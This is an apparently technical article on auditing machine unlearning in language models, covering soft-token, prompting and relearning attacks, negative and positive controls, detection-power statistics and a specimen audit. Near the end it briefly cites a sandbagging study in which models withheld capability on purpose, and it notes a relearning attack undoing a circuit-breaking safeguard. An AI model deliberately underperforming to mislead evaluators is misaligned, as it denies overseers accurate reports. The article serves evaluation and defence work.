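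A moderate false-positive rate weakens a null result only a little. Auditor A's attack in the first section had a power of 95% and no false positives, so its null result provides 4.3 bits of evidence against retention. With a false-positive rate of 50%, it would provide 3.3 bits. The same false-positive rate weakens a reported recovery far more, since the recovery would raise a 50% probability of retention only to 66% (all figures calculated here). A null result becomes nearly uninformative only when the false-positive rate is close to the power, as it is for some popular attacks.

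The formula takes an absolute value, so it gives a positive number of bits even when an attack succeeds more often on models without the knowledge, perhaps because unlearning has damaged the models that retain it. In that case, the attack's failure makes retention more likely, so the auditor should check which rate is higher before reading the result as evidence of removal.

Kaur considers the false-positive rate harder to estimate than the power, but an upper limit on it is enough for a cautious claim. If the power is 0.9 and the auditor knows only that the false-positive rate is below 0.3, a null result provides at least 2.8 bits of evidence that the knowledge is absent.

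### An attack that works on everything

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. In a soft-token attack, the auditor adds a few extra lists to the prompt and adjusts their numbers directly until the model writes the text she is looking for. These lists need not correspond to any real word. Researchers had used such attacks to argue that unlearned models still held the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

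Their main test used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each. They compared nine versions of each of two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One had never seen TOFU, one had learned it, and seven had learned it and then gone through different unlearning methods aimed at a tenth of the authors. For each question, the attack optimised its soft tokens for up to 3,000 steps, and if that failed, it tried again with twice as many tokens. They measured difficulty by the number of tokens needed, which should have been higher if unlearning had worked.

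| Version | Llama-2, average tokens needed | Llama-3, average tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Taught the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Taught, then unlearned (lowest and highest of seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No two versions of the same model differed significantly. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two tokens drew out every answer.

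The attack got the same answers out of models that had never learned them, so its success on the unlearned models isn't evidence of whether unlearning worked. Without the first row, an auditor would have seen the unlearned models produce the answers as easily as the taught model did, and would have concluded that all seven methods had failed. They may well have failed, since simple rewording is known to defeat most of them, but this attack can't show whether they did.

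The number of tokens varied a lot from question to question, so the comparison might have missed a small difference between versions. In a less ambiguous experiment, Chen and colleagues generated strings of random characters, which no training set would contain, and optimised soft tokens to produce them with nothing else in the prompt. One token could force 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. Some runs had to start again from a different random seed, but never more than ten times for one string.

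This is less surprising given how much a soft token can store. The string's 150 characters, each drawn from a set of 94, hold about 980 bits, and a single soft token in these models has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is ample room for the string (calculated here). Chen and colleagues compare the attack to training a model on one example, after which the model naturally produces the output it was trained to produce.

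They also trained a classifier to distinguish tokens optimised on the never-taught models from tokens optimised on the taught ones. It could memorise its training examples, but its results for the unlearned models were inconclusive.

A second test used the Harry Potter model from the first section, and the attack again needed only about four to six tokens. The comparison model was an ordinary Llama-3, which was surely trained on text about Harry Potter, so the test had no negative control. Tests on famous material will often have this problem.

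The attack's basic fault is that the auditor must supply the answer before searching for it. Chen and colleagues think attacks restricted to real words might suit audits better because such attacks are weaker, but they left that idea for later work. A more direct remedy is to optimise the attack on some questions and score it on others.

### Evaluations that teach during the test

Scoring on other questions helps, but information can still leak from the attack into the score. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this leakage with both training and prompting.

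The training experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. The team wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions about other authors. Because the authors are invented, learning about one should not help with questions about another, yet accuracy rose significantly. The team attributes the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark. A relearning attack on TOFU can therefore show a gain when there is nothing to recover. Deeb and Roger saw no such gain in a model that was never taught their birthday dataset. The size of the problem depends on the dataset, so each forget set needs its own negative control.

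The team first estimated how much information an attack prompt could carry. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a 100-token prompt on fewer than ten questions, and it raised their RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to almost 55%. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prompt could hold roughly 1,500 bits. Storing the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have held them all.

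This is only a limit on capacity. The search used the answers to fewer than ten questions, so it could not directly write the other thousand or more into the prompt. It could have done so indirectly, because it also rewarded prompts that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model, which could answer the questions. An auditor who uses the original checkpoint to guide an attack should run the same guided attack on a negative control, to check whether the attack transfers knowledge from the original model.

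The team then deliberately tried to move knowledge through a prompt. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions, then optimised a prompt on this model using seven of those questions. When they put the same prompt in front of the test questions, the untouched model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They read this as a sign that the prompt supplied answers to the untouched model. The prompt may also have helped that model use what it already knew, or taught it a trick for multiple-choice questions. Optimising a second prompt on the untouched model would help distinguish these explanations.

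A model could score above chance on WMDP biology by using a trick instead of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% in Łucki and colleagues' tests, so a threshold halfway between guessing and the original model's score would be about 45%. A model with no knowledge of biology could cross that threshold by learning to prefer long answers, and the auditor would record a recovery.

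An auditor can expose such tricks by changing the form of the question. With the optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they let it write an answer and checked the text. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored accuracy to the original level when the researchers scored letters, but not when they scored the probability of each answer's full text. The shortfall was largest for models unlearned with NPO.

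Feng and colleagues draw two principles from their experiments. An evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*), and it should test the model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended writing (*downstream task awareness*). They suggest giving every attacker a stated "injection budget" and reporting leakage separately for each question format.

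The bit budget would rule out extreme cases such as soft tokens, but the number of bits doesn't reliably predict false positives. Three hundred million tokens of irrelevant text may teach a model nothing about the forget set, while one well-chosen hint may give away an answer. Running the attack on a negative control measures false positives directly, using the same questions and scoring.

### Models that lack the knowledge

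The ideal negative control is a version of the audited model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Ha and colleagues could do this for their image classifiers, but retraining a large language model is usually too expensive.

Planting the facts makes it easy for the auditor to get a comparison model that was never trained on them. She can use the model as it was before planting, or repeat only the planting stage without the facts to be forgotten. The second option is a better match because that model has had similar training and has learned the format, so any difference between it and the audited model after the attack is more likely to come from the facts themselves.

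Neither option exists for knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, such as virology. For that case, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models in August 2025, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They used either the full data or versions from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. A language model generated lists of suspicious terms, and the stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter sent such documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which let some back in. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The team released the models, so an auditor can use an unfiltered model that has the knowledge and a filtered one that mostly lacks it.

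The team's most useful result for an auditor came from an attack that trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This training did not raise the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology. But it quickly undid the protection on the unfiltered model to which the team had applied *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects. A knowledge audit needs an attack that recovers suppressed knowledge without teaching it to models that lack it.

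Training on threat-related papers is a harsher test because it teaches the subject. The filtered models still resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than any comparable earlier study had tried. Teaching the material from scratch therefore takes much longer than a short relearning attack, so if such an attack restores a high score, it has probably recovered knowledge the model already had. An auditor could set a limit on the attack's length by plotting the filtered twin's score against the number of training steps and stopping the attack before the step at which the twin's score starts to rise.

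Other attacks did produce false positives. When O'Brien and colleagues optimised small changes to the activations on 32 questions, the filtered models improved markedly on other multiple-choice questions. The models didn't improve when the researchers hid the options and compared the probability of each answer's text. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple choice from the attack.

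Training on false information produced a surprising false positive. The team had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers to make them wrong, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make the models more resistant. The models' scores on the real questions often went up. They couldn't have learned the correct answers from incorrect biology, so the researchers again suspect that the text made them better at exploiting the test. An auditor could use this as a control by running the relearning attack with false versions of its training data. Any gain that remains isn't recovered knowledge, or at least isn't knowledge that the training facts supplied.

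The filtered models could also answer well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. A prompt attack that adds background material can therefore succeed on a model that lacks the tested knowledge, so the auditor should give the negative control the same material.

These twins have limits as controls. Filters miss some of the text they target, so a filtered model may contain a little of the knowledge, and an attack that recovers it would look like a false alarm. The team stopped improving the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on WMDP biology, which leaves only a modest gap for an attack to close. If an auditor were testing a much larger model, the negative control would also differ from it in size, data and general ability.

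None of these models has been through unlearning, either, so unlike GradDiff in the six-checkpoint comparison, they have no general damage for a relearning attack to repair. The auditor could apply the same unlearning to the negative control before attacking it. If its score then recovers to the level the undamaged control reaches, repair explains the gain.

### Thirty models that know and thirty that don't

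A single negative control gives a score to compare against, but estimating a false-positive rate requires a set of models. The largest published sets come from Dorna and colleagues, who used them in *OpenUnlearning* to compare ways of measuring what a model knows.

All 60 models start from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The 30 positive ones learned about all the TOFU authors. The 30 negative ones learned about 90% of them and never saw the true facts about the other 20 authors. To stop a metric from succeeding by accident, the team varied how it trained the models:

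- The positive models met the 20 authors in one of three forms, namely the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or long biographies.
- Some negative models learned wrong answers to the same questions, some read biographies of real celebrities, and the rest got no substitute.
- Each of these six versions went through training at five learning rates, and the team saved a copy after 5 and after 10 passes through the data.

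The wrong-answer models are a clever part of the design. They have learned the invented authors' names and the style of the questions, so a metric that responds only to familiarity will classify them as models that have learned the facts. The pools are less varied than their size suggests, because each contains two copies from each of 15 training runs, and every model shares the same starting point and the same invented authors.

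Dorna and colleagues scored each metric by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is also the probability that the metric gives a randomly chosen model that knows the facts a higher score than a randomly chosen model that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 30 models of each kind there are 900 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means the metric ranked 855 of them correctly.

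Two studies from 2026 reuse the design. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* kept the same pool size, benchmark and model size. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built similar pools from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text. The table gives the AUC for some of the metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Images and text, 2026 |
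|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Preference for the right answer over a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of an answer the model needs to see to complete it | 0.92 | 0.891 | – |
| Probability | Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.707 | – |
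| Min-K%++ | Membership inference from the least likely tokens | 0.81 | 0.816 | 0.586 |
| Activation patching | Whether the answer survives in the activations | – | 0.971 | – |
| KS test | Difference from a never-taught model's pattern of Truth Ratios | – | – | 0.991 |

The two text studies agree closely on some metrics but differ by 0.07 on ROUGE, so small gaps in the table aren't reliable. The ranking also changes with the setting. Truth Ratio was the best of the 12 metrics in 2025 but only middling on the multimodal model, where accuracy on classification questions scored only 0.604. An auditor therefore can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on one benchmark holds for another.

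The top metric in each 2026 study uses a never-taught model as its reference, but having such a reference doesn't guarantee a good metric. The activation-patching study also added a never-taught reference model to four membership inference metrics, and none of their AUCs changed by more than 0.02.

### What the AUC leaves out

An audit uses one threshold, whereas the AUC averages over all of them. A metric that scores 24 of the 30 models with the knowledge above every model without it, and the other 6 below, has an AUC of 0.8. A threshold just below those 24 gives 80% power and no false positives, so a null result lowers a 50% probability of retention to about 17%. A second metric, which scores 6 of the models without the knowledge above every model with it and the other 24 below, also has an AUC of 0.8. But a threshold just above those 24 gives it 100% power with 20% false positives, so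 a null result would be close to conclusive evidence that the knowledge is gone. The first metric is better for proving that knowledge remains, and the second for arguing that it has gone.

A more serious limit is that none of the 30 knowing models had been through unlearning. They answer questions about the authors freely, so a metric only has to detect knowledge they already show. An unlearned model may hold the same facts but be blocked from stating them, and the AUC doesn't measure whether the metric can detect them in that case. Comparing word overlap separates models that state the facts from models that lack them fairly well, but it would fail completely on a model that has learned to reply "I don't know".

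Activation patching at least examines the model's internal activations, not only its output. It copies the unlearned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the answer should appear, and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. If the copied activations still hold the fact, the original model can use them and the probability hardly changes.

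But the original model knows the answer itself, and might supply it whatever the copied activations contain. The study handles this with a negative control. It first copies in activations from a model that never learned the fact, and records that fall as well. For each layer, the share erased is

fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the never-taught model's activations,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Layers where the never-taught model causes almost no fall don't count, because there the original model supplies the answer unaided.

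In one example, a model had learned to say it didn't know an author's genre, historical fiction. The logit lens gave the fact an erasure score of 0.80, but activation patching gave it 0.21 because the original model could still recover the genre from most layers. The activation patching score is more persuasive, but nobody had independent proof of what this model knew.

The study also found that leaving out the never-taught model barely changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994). But the scores no longer had a fixed upper end, so an auditor could tell which model had forgotten more, but not whether any had forgotten as much as a model that never had the knowledge.

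### Comparing how fast models relearn

Dorna and colleagues came closer to an audit when they attacked unlearned models. They took roughly 400, made with eight methods, and for each metric kept those that looked unlearned by that metric and had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. They trained each for one pass through the forget set itself, which would teach the facts to any model. To allow for that, they gave the same training to models that had never seen the facts, and calculated

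*r* = (gain of the never-taught model) / (gain of the unlearned model),

counting anything above 1 as 1. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model learned no faster than one meeting the facts for the first time. At 0.5 it gained twice as much, which suggests that some of the knowledge was there already and the metric had missed it.

Truth Ratio scored only 0.43 on this test, despite its AUC of 0.95. It was excellent at detecting open knowledge but had evidently passed many models that still held some of that knowledge. ROUGE scored 0.48 and Extraction Strength 0.68. Paraphrased probability scored 0.98, but this stability is less impressive because the metric had separated the two pools poorly to begin with.

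Comparing gains can mislead because some unlearning methods push a model's score below that of a model that never knew the facts. Suppose the never-taught model rises from 30% to 60% under the attack, and an unlearned model rises from 0% to 60%. The ratio of the gains is 0.5, which looks like retained knowledge, but both models finish with the same score, and the unlearned model may have gained more only because it started lower. An auditor should also compare the final scores, and treat the result as recovery only if the unlearned model's is clearly higher.

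The activation-patching study changed the formula so that it penalises a gap in either direction:

*R* = 1 − |*g*<sub>u</sub> − *g*<sub>n</sub>| / (|*g*<sub>u</sub>| + |*g*<sub>n</sub>|),

where *g*<sub>u</sub> and *g*<sub>n</sub> are the changes in the unlearned and never-taught models. Truth Ratio fell to 0.23 and ROUGE to 0.20, while activation patching scored 0.90. The study attributes the ROUGE result to unlearned models regaining their answers far faster than the never-taught model could learn them.

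An auditor could adapt the two pools to measure an attack. She would hide the facts in the 30 models that contain them, using a method that leaves the facts in place, such as the frozen layers that Deeb and Roger used. She would then apply the same procedure to the 30 models that lack the facts. The first pool would test whether the attack recovers hidden knowledge, and the second would test whether it adds knowledge that wasn't there. Counting the attack's successes in each pool, at a threshold fixed beforehand, would give both rates in Kaur's formula.

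## How is the false-negative rate calculated and reported?

The false-negative rate takes only a single division to calculate. The harder parts are deciding what to count and working out how far the true rate could be from the observed one. An auditor can go about it like this:

1. Write down the whole procedure, including every attack, every setting it will try, the number of attempts, the grader, and the score that counts as a recovery. Practise only on models that will not be in the count.
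2. Choose how much knowledge the positive controls will retain, and how many to build.
3. Build the positive and negative controls, and check without the attack that each positive control holds the knowledge. Discard any that fail this check before attacking anything.
4. Run the procedure on all the controls and on the audited model, in random order.
5. Divide the misses by the number of positive controls, and calculate a confidence limit.
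6. Report the counts, the limit and any discarded models beside the audit's result.

The auditor has to set the threshold before seeing the scores. Otherwise, she could lower it until every positive control counts as found, or raise it until the audited model passes.

### From a count to a limit

Suppose an attack finds the knowledge in all 10 of an auditor's positive controls. The observed false-negative rate is 0%, but an attack that misses one model in ten on average would also find the knowledge in all 10 about 35% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to know the lowest detection power that could plausibly give this result.

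If the power is *d*, the chance of finding all *n* controls is *d<sup>n</sup>*. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the power at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Positive controls, all found | Power is at least | False-negative rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

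An auditor who always reports this limit will overstate the power in at most 5% of her audits. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks use the same calculation. NASA requires 29 flawed specimens for one of its standard tests of an inspection method, which is the number that gives 90% in the table.

Misses make the formula a little longer. If the false-negative rate is *q*, the chance of *k* or fewer misses among *n* controls is

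Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q<sup>i</sup>*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* controls out of *n*. The upper limit on the false-negative rate is the *q* that makes this sum 0.05. Statistical software calls it the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson limit.

Auditor A in the first section found 19 of 20 positive controls. With one miss, the equation is

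(1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup> + 20*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>19</sup> = 0.05,

and its solution is *q* = 0.216. Her observed false-negative rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 22%. At that higher rate, her null result would lower a 50% probability of retention only to 18%, not to the 5% calculated earlier.

To show a power of at least 90%, an auditor needs 29 controls with no misses, 46 with one miss or 61 with two. She has to choose the number beforehand. If she plans for 29, the attack misses one, and she then builds 17 more to try for 45 out of 46, the attack gets two chances to pass. An attack with a power of exactly 90% would pass this two-stage test about 7% of the time, not 5%.

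The false-positive rate needs a limit too, and the same equation gives it, with false alarms in place of misses.

### Count models, not facts or runs

Suppose an auditor has 10 positive controls, each holding 100 facts, and her attack recovers 900 of the 1,000 facts. If she treats each fact as a separate trial, her lower limit on the power is about 88%. But if the attack recovered every fact in nine models and none in the tenth, it succeeded on 9 of 10 models, which gives a lower limit of 61%. The second figure is the relevant one because she wants to know how likely the attack is to fail on the next model, and facts in the same model tend to be recovered or missed together.

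Inspectors of aircraft parts have made the same mistake. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), the US Department of Defense's handbook on testing inspection methods, works through data from four engine disks. When the analyst pools all the cracks as if they came from one inspection, the method seems to find cracks of 132 mils (thousandths of an inch) with 90% probability and 95% confidence. When the analyst treats each disk as a separate inspection, that size rises to 788 mils. The average curve is the same in both analyses, but the four disks gave such different results that the average is a poor guide to a fifth. The handbook compares pooling them to averaging the weights of grapes and grapefruit, because a larger sample makes the average more precise but it still doesn't describe either fruit.

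Each control therefore counts once, no matter how many questions the auditor asks it or how many times she attacks it. If she plans to attack the audited model with three random seeds and report a success if any seed succeeds, she should do the same to each control and record one result for it.

Separate model files may not be independent controls. An attack that detected the knowledge in all 30 of the *OpenUnlearning* models that contain it would seem to have a power of at least 90%, but those models come from only 15 training runs, and counting runs instead lowers the bound to 82%. To make controls independent, an auditor should give each its own facts, training run and round of hiding. She should also vary the hiding method, because a limit calculated from 29 models that all use the same method applies only to that method.

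When people choose and adjust the attacks, results can also vary between auditors. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* warns against testing a manual inspection with only the best inspector. In an example from *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) calculate a separate detection limit for each of ten inspectors who examine the same 60 flaws. They then use the average and spread of these limits to set a flaw size that most inspectors would find.

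### Power depends on how much is left

A single figure for detection power doesn't show how much knowledge the controls retained. An attack may detect nearly every model that retains the whole forget set but hardly any that retain a tenth of it.

Crack inspectors also once used a single figure, the number of cracks found divided by the number present, whatever their size. Later they sorted the cracks by size, but having fewer cracks in each group made each estimate less certain. They now usually fit a curve to all the results, which gives the probability of detection at each crack size. According to *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, the aim is to learn "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest one it can find.

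For an unlearning audit, let *a* be the share of the forget set that a control retains. A common form of the curve is

*d*(*a*) = *a<sup>k</sup>* / (*a<sup>k</sup>* + *a*<sub>50</sub><sup>*k*</sup>),

where *a*<sub>50</sub> is the share at which the attack succeeds half the time and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Software estimates both from a list of controls, each with its retained share and a hit or a miss. To find the share that gives 90% power, the auditor solves for *a*:

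*a*<sub>90</sub> = *a*<sub>50</sub> × 9<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

If *a*<sub>50</sub> is 12% and *k* is 3, then *a*<sub>90</sub> is 25%. This is the detection limit at 90% power, so the attack should find nine in ten models that retain a quarter of the forget set. But *a*<sub>50</sub> and *k* are estimated from a limited number of controls, so engineers quote a larger size, *a*<sub>90/95</sub>, which allows for that uncertainty with 95% confidence.

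A recovery attack can miss retained knowledge in an individual model even when that knowledge is above the detection limit. Similarly, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), the current standard from the technical standards organisation ASTM, notes that a method that detects cracks of one size with a given probability may still miss a particular larger crack.

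Most of the controls should retain an amount of knowledge that the attack might or might not detect. A damage-tolerance handbook published by AFGROW says that very large cracks, which inspectors nearly always find, add almost nothing to the precision of the detection curve. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* recommends at least 60 flaws for hit-or-miss data and notes that test sets tend to have too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make. Auditors will be tempted to do the same, because a control that retains all the knowledge is easier to build than one that retains a tenth of it.

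Planted facts let her set the amount, since she can teach one control all of the facts and another only half.

A curve based on the retained share doesn't account for hiding methods that may defeat an attack completely, however much knowledge is left. This weakness matters more for models than for metal. If a quarter of the controls use such a hiding method, the power will level off at 75% and never reach 90%. The formula above assumes that power climbs to 100%, so it would fit these data badly and give a misleading limit. Plotting the results for each hiding method separately would reveal the problem.

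An auditor who lacks the resources to measure a whole curve can test one or two fixed amounts and calculate a binomial limit for each. According to AFGROW, NASA used this approach to qualify its vendors' inspections, while the Air Force preferred the full curve because it is more useful.

The attack's budget also changes the curve. More training steps or prompts usually move it to the left, so the attack finds smaller remnants, until the attack becomes long enough to destroy the knowledge. An attack might have a detection limit of 25% with 500 training steps and 60% with 50, so the auditor must report the limit for the budget she used on the audited model.

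The threshold also matters, because a lower one detects smaller remnants but raises more false alarms. In one example in *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, background noise alone exceeds the chosen threshold 11% of the time.

### Finding a large effect proves little about a moderate one

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example of a positive control that was too easy. The paper studies which kinds of questions a language model gets wrong more often, such as long ones. For each property, its procedure takes the difference in error rate between questions with and without that property, and compares it with the differences for "decoys", which are the same yes/no labels shuffled at random among the questions. It then checks the properties that pass on a separate set of questions and reports only differences of at least 10 percentage points.

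The first test of the procedure used 160 questions, half of which were deliberately made harder by requiring a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others, and the procedure confirmed this difference of 57.5 points. When later applied to samples from two public benchmarks, the procedure confirmed nothing.

Repantis and colleagues' procedure detected the planted difficulty, but they conclude that their two null results can't rule out moderate differences. They simulated smaller effects using the sample sizes from all three tests. The procedure confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points in only 0.4% to 9.7% of the simulations. It reached a power of about 80% only when the difference was 36 or 37 points in two of the set-ups, and 46 or 47 in the third.

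A control that retains the whole forget set is like the 57.5-point effect. It shows that the attack works at all, but an auditor who tests only such controls can't rule out that a model has kept a fifth of the knowledge.

With the 10-point minimum for reporting a difference, more data would not help the procedure reliably report a true difference of 5 points. Similarly, an auditor who requires 20 correct answers out of 200 before calling something a recovery will nearly always miss a model that has kept 10 facts, even with a perfect attack.

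### Several attacks have one power between them

Most audits use several attacks and report a recovery if any of them succeeds. The power of the whole set cannot be calculated from the power of each attack alone.

Take two attacks that each find 80% of the positive controls. If both miss the same 20%, the second adds nothing and the pair finds 80%. If they miss different models, the pair finds 100%. Only if their misses are independent is the power

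1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

Models that resist one attack often resist others, as in the six-checkpoint comparison, so an auditor shouldn't assume that attacks fail independently. The auditor instead has to run every attack on every control, using a fresh copy each time, and count a control as found if at least one attack succeeds.

She has to do the same with the negative controls, because false alarms also add up. The final game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is an extreme case. If the auditors had flagged every model that looked suspicious in either phase, they would have caught both withholding models but also flagged all three benign ones (calculated here from the auditors' verdicts).

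### The grader makes mistakes too

When a model writes its answers out in full, another model usually grades them. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how often such a grader is wrong in *RedacBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI can remove sensitive information from documents. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether a reader could still infer each of 8,053 statements from a text. It missed 1.45% of the statements that did follow from the text. After they removed the supporting evidence, it still judged that 211 statements (2.62%) could be inferred.

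These rates are low, but whether they matter depends on the threshold, the number of accepted answers an auditor requires before she reports a recovery. If a model has lost all 200 facts in a forget set and the grader wrongly accepts 2.62% of its answers, the grader will accept about five. With a threshold of one, the auditor will almost certainly report a recovery that didn't happen (99.5%, if the grader's errors are independent). With a threshold of 20, the grader's errors alone will almost never be enough for her to report one.

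She can also correct the score. Let *s* be the share of answers that the grader accepts, *u* the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and *v* the rate at which it rejects right ones. The true share of right answers is about

(*s* − *u*) / (1 − *u* − *v*).

With the rates from *RedacBench*, a measured score of 10% becomes 7.7%.

The measured power does not need a separate correction for grader error if the same grader marked the controls, because its mistakes have already affected the count of hits and misses. But the measured power can still be wrong if the controls' answers are easier to grade, since a grader that rarely misjudges an invented birthday may often misjudge a paragraph on virology. The auditor should therefore have someone check a sample of answers from both kinds of model by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one.

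### How small a remnant can a set of questions reveal?

The closest thing to a worked-out method for planning such an audit comes from research on benchmark contamination. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) consider an auditor who suspects that a model trained on some of a test's questions. She scores each question, for example by the model's error on its text, and compares the average with the average for questions the model never saw. If she finds no difference, she has the same problem as an unlearning auditor with a null result.

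They summarise a score by its efficacy, which the auditor estimates from questions whose status she knows:

*e* = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items.

Suppose a fraction *α* of the *m* items in the audit were in the training data. Their presence shifts the average score by *α* times the full difference between seen and unseen items. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of *m*, so the shift amounts to *αe*√*m* standard errors. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the shift has to be about 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors. The smallest fraction that the audit can detect is therefore

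*α*<sub>min</sub> ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

The same reasoning can apply to an unlearned model if *α* stands for the fraction of the forget set that it retains. Say an attack gives each fact a score, the model's probability of the right answer. In the controls, this averages 0.40 for facts the model holds and 0.25 for facts it lacks, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the latter. The efficacy is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. With 400 facts in the forget set,

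*α*<sub>min</sub> ≈ 2.486 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.25.

If the model had kept a quarter of the facts, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting retained knowledge. Detecting half that fraction with the same probability would require testing four times as many facts or using an attack twice as effective.

That calculation assumes that the auditor knows the exact average score for absent facts. If she estimates it from *n*<sub>0</sub> such facts, Shihab and colleagues replace *m* with 1/(1/*m* + 1/*n*<sub>0</sub>). With 250 comparison facts, *m* falls from 400 to about 154, and the smallest detectable fraction rises from 25% to 40% (calculated here). Asking about the same fact ten times doesn't increase *m*, because they count all the answers about one fact as a single observation.

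The first of two tests of the method used the efficacy from one half of the data to predict the power of audits on the other half, for six combinations of model and text. The predictions were good, with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. But all six combinations had failed one of the study's own validity checks.

The second test checked whether an auditor could use the formula to work out how many items she needs. For 12 new combinations, nine of which passed the checks, the researchers calculated the number that should give 80% power when a fifth of the items were in the training data. The formula gave numbers between 14 and 72. Actual power fell short of 80% in all nine cases, ranging from 1% to 74%. In the eight cases where they could estimate the number needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of it.

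Shihab and colleagues suspect the formula fails because it assumes the average score follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with so few items, and because their significance test was stricter than its nominal 5%. They didn't separate the two causes. The formula might be more accurate for an audit of 400 facts than for one of 40, but 25% is still only a rough guide.

They had more success with simulation. They built artificial audits by drawing scores at random from known seen and unseen items, ran the real significance test on each, and increased the number of items until the test succeeded at least 80% of the time. In eight of the nine cases, the resulting audits had between 78.5% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80%, so it gave no sample size, whereas the formula gave a sample size of 22 items, which had only 1% power. An unlearning auditor could run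 the same simulation with scores from her controls, drawing a quarter from retained facts and three-quarters from absent ones.

The formula and the simulation both account for variation between facts, but they assume that retained facts will score similarly in the audited model and the controls. If the attack fails on an entire model, testing more facts won't help. The only way to measure how often this happens is to run the attack on separate control models and count how many it fails on.

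### A specimen audit

In this invented example, a bank trained a model on the records of 200 customers and later unlearned them. An auditor wants to know whether the model still contains the records.

Her procedure uses three attacks: prompting with a fixed set of prompts, removing one direction from the activations, and fine-tuning on other customers' records. After each attack, she asks one question about each of the 200 customers. She counts a recovery if the grader accepts at least 20 answers after any one attack.

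The bank also gives her the model as it was before it learned the records. From this she builds 90 positive controls, each with its own set of 200 invented customers. She teaches 30 controls all 200 records, another 30 only 100, and the last 30 only 40. She confirms that each control has learned its records, then hides the records in one of two ways. For half the controls at each level, she freezes the lower layers that store the records and applies unlearning to the upper ones. For the other half, she lets unlearning change any weights except those that store the records. She also trains 60 negative controls on different customers from the ones she asks about, then treats them in the same two ways.

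| Models | Number | Found by prompts | Found by removing a direction | Found by fine-tuning | Found by any attack | 95% limit for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive controls, 200 records | 30 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | Power at least 90% |
| Positive controls, 100 records | 30 | 11 | 20 | 25 | 28 | Power at least 80% |
| Positive controls, 40 records | 30 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 17 | Power at least 40% |
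| Negative controls | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | False-positive rate at most 10.1% |
| Original checkpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Audited model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

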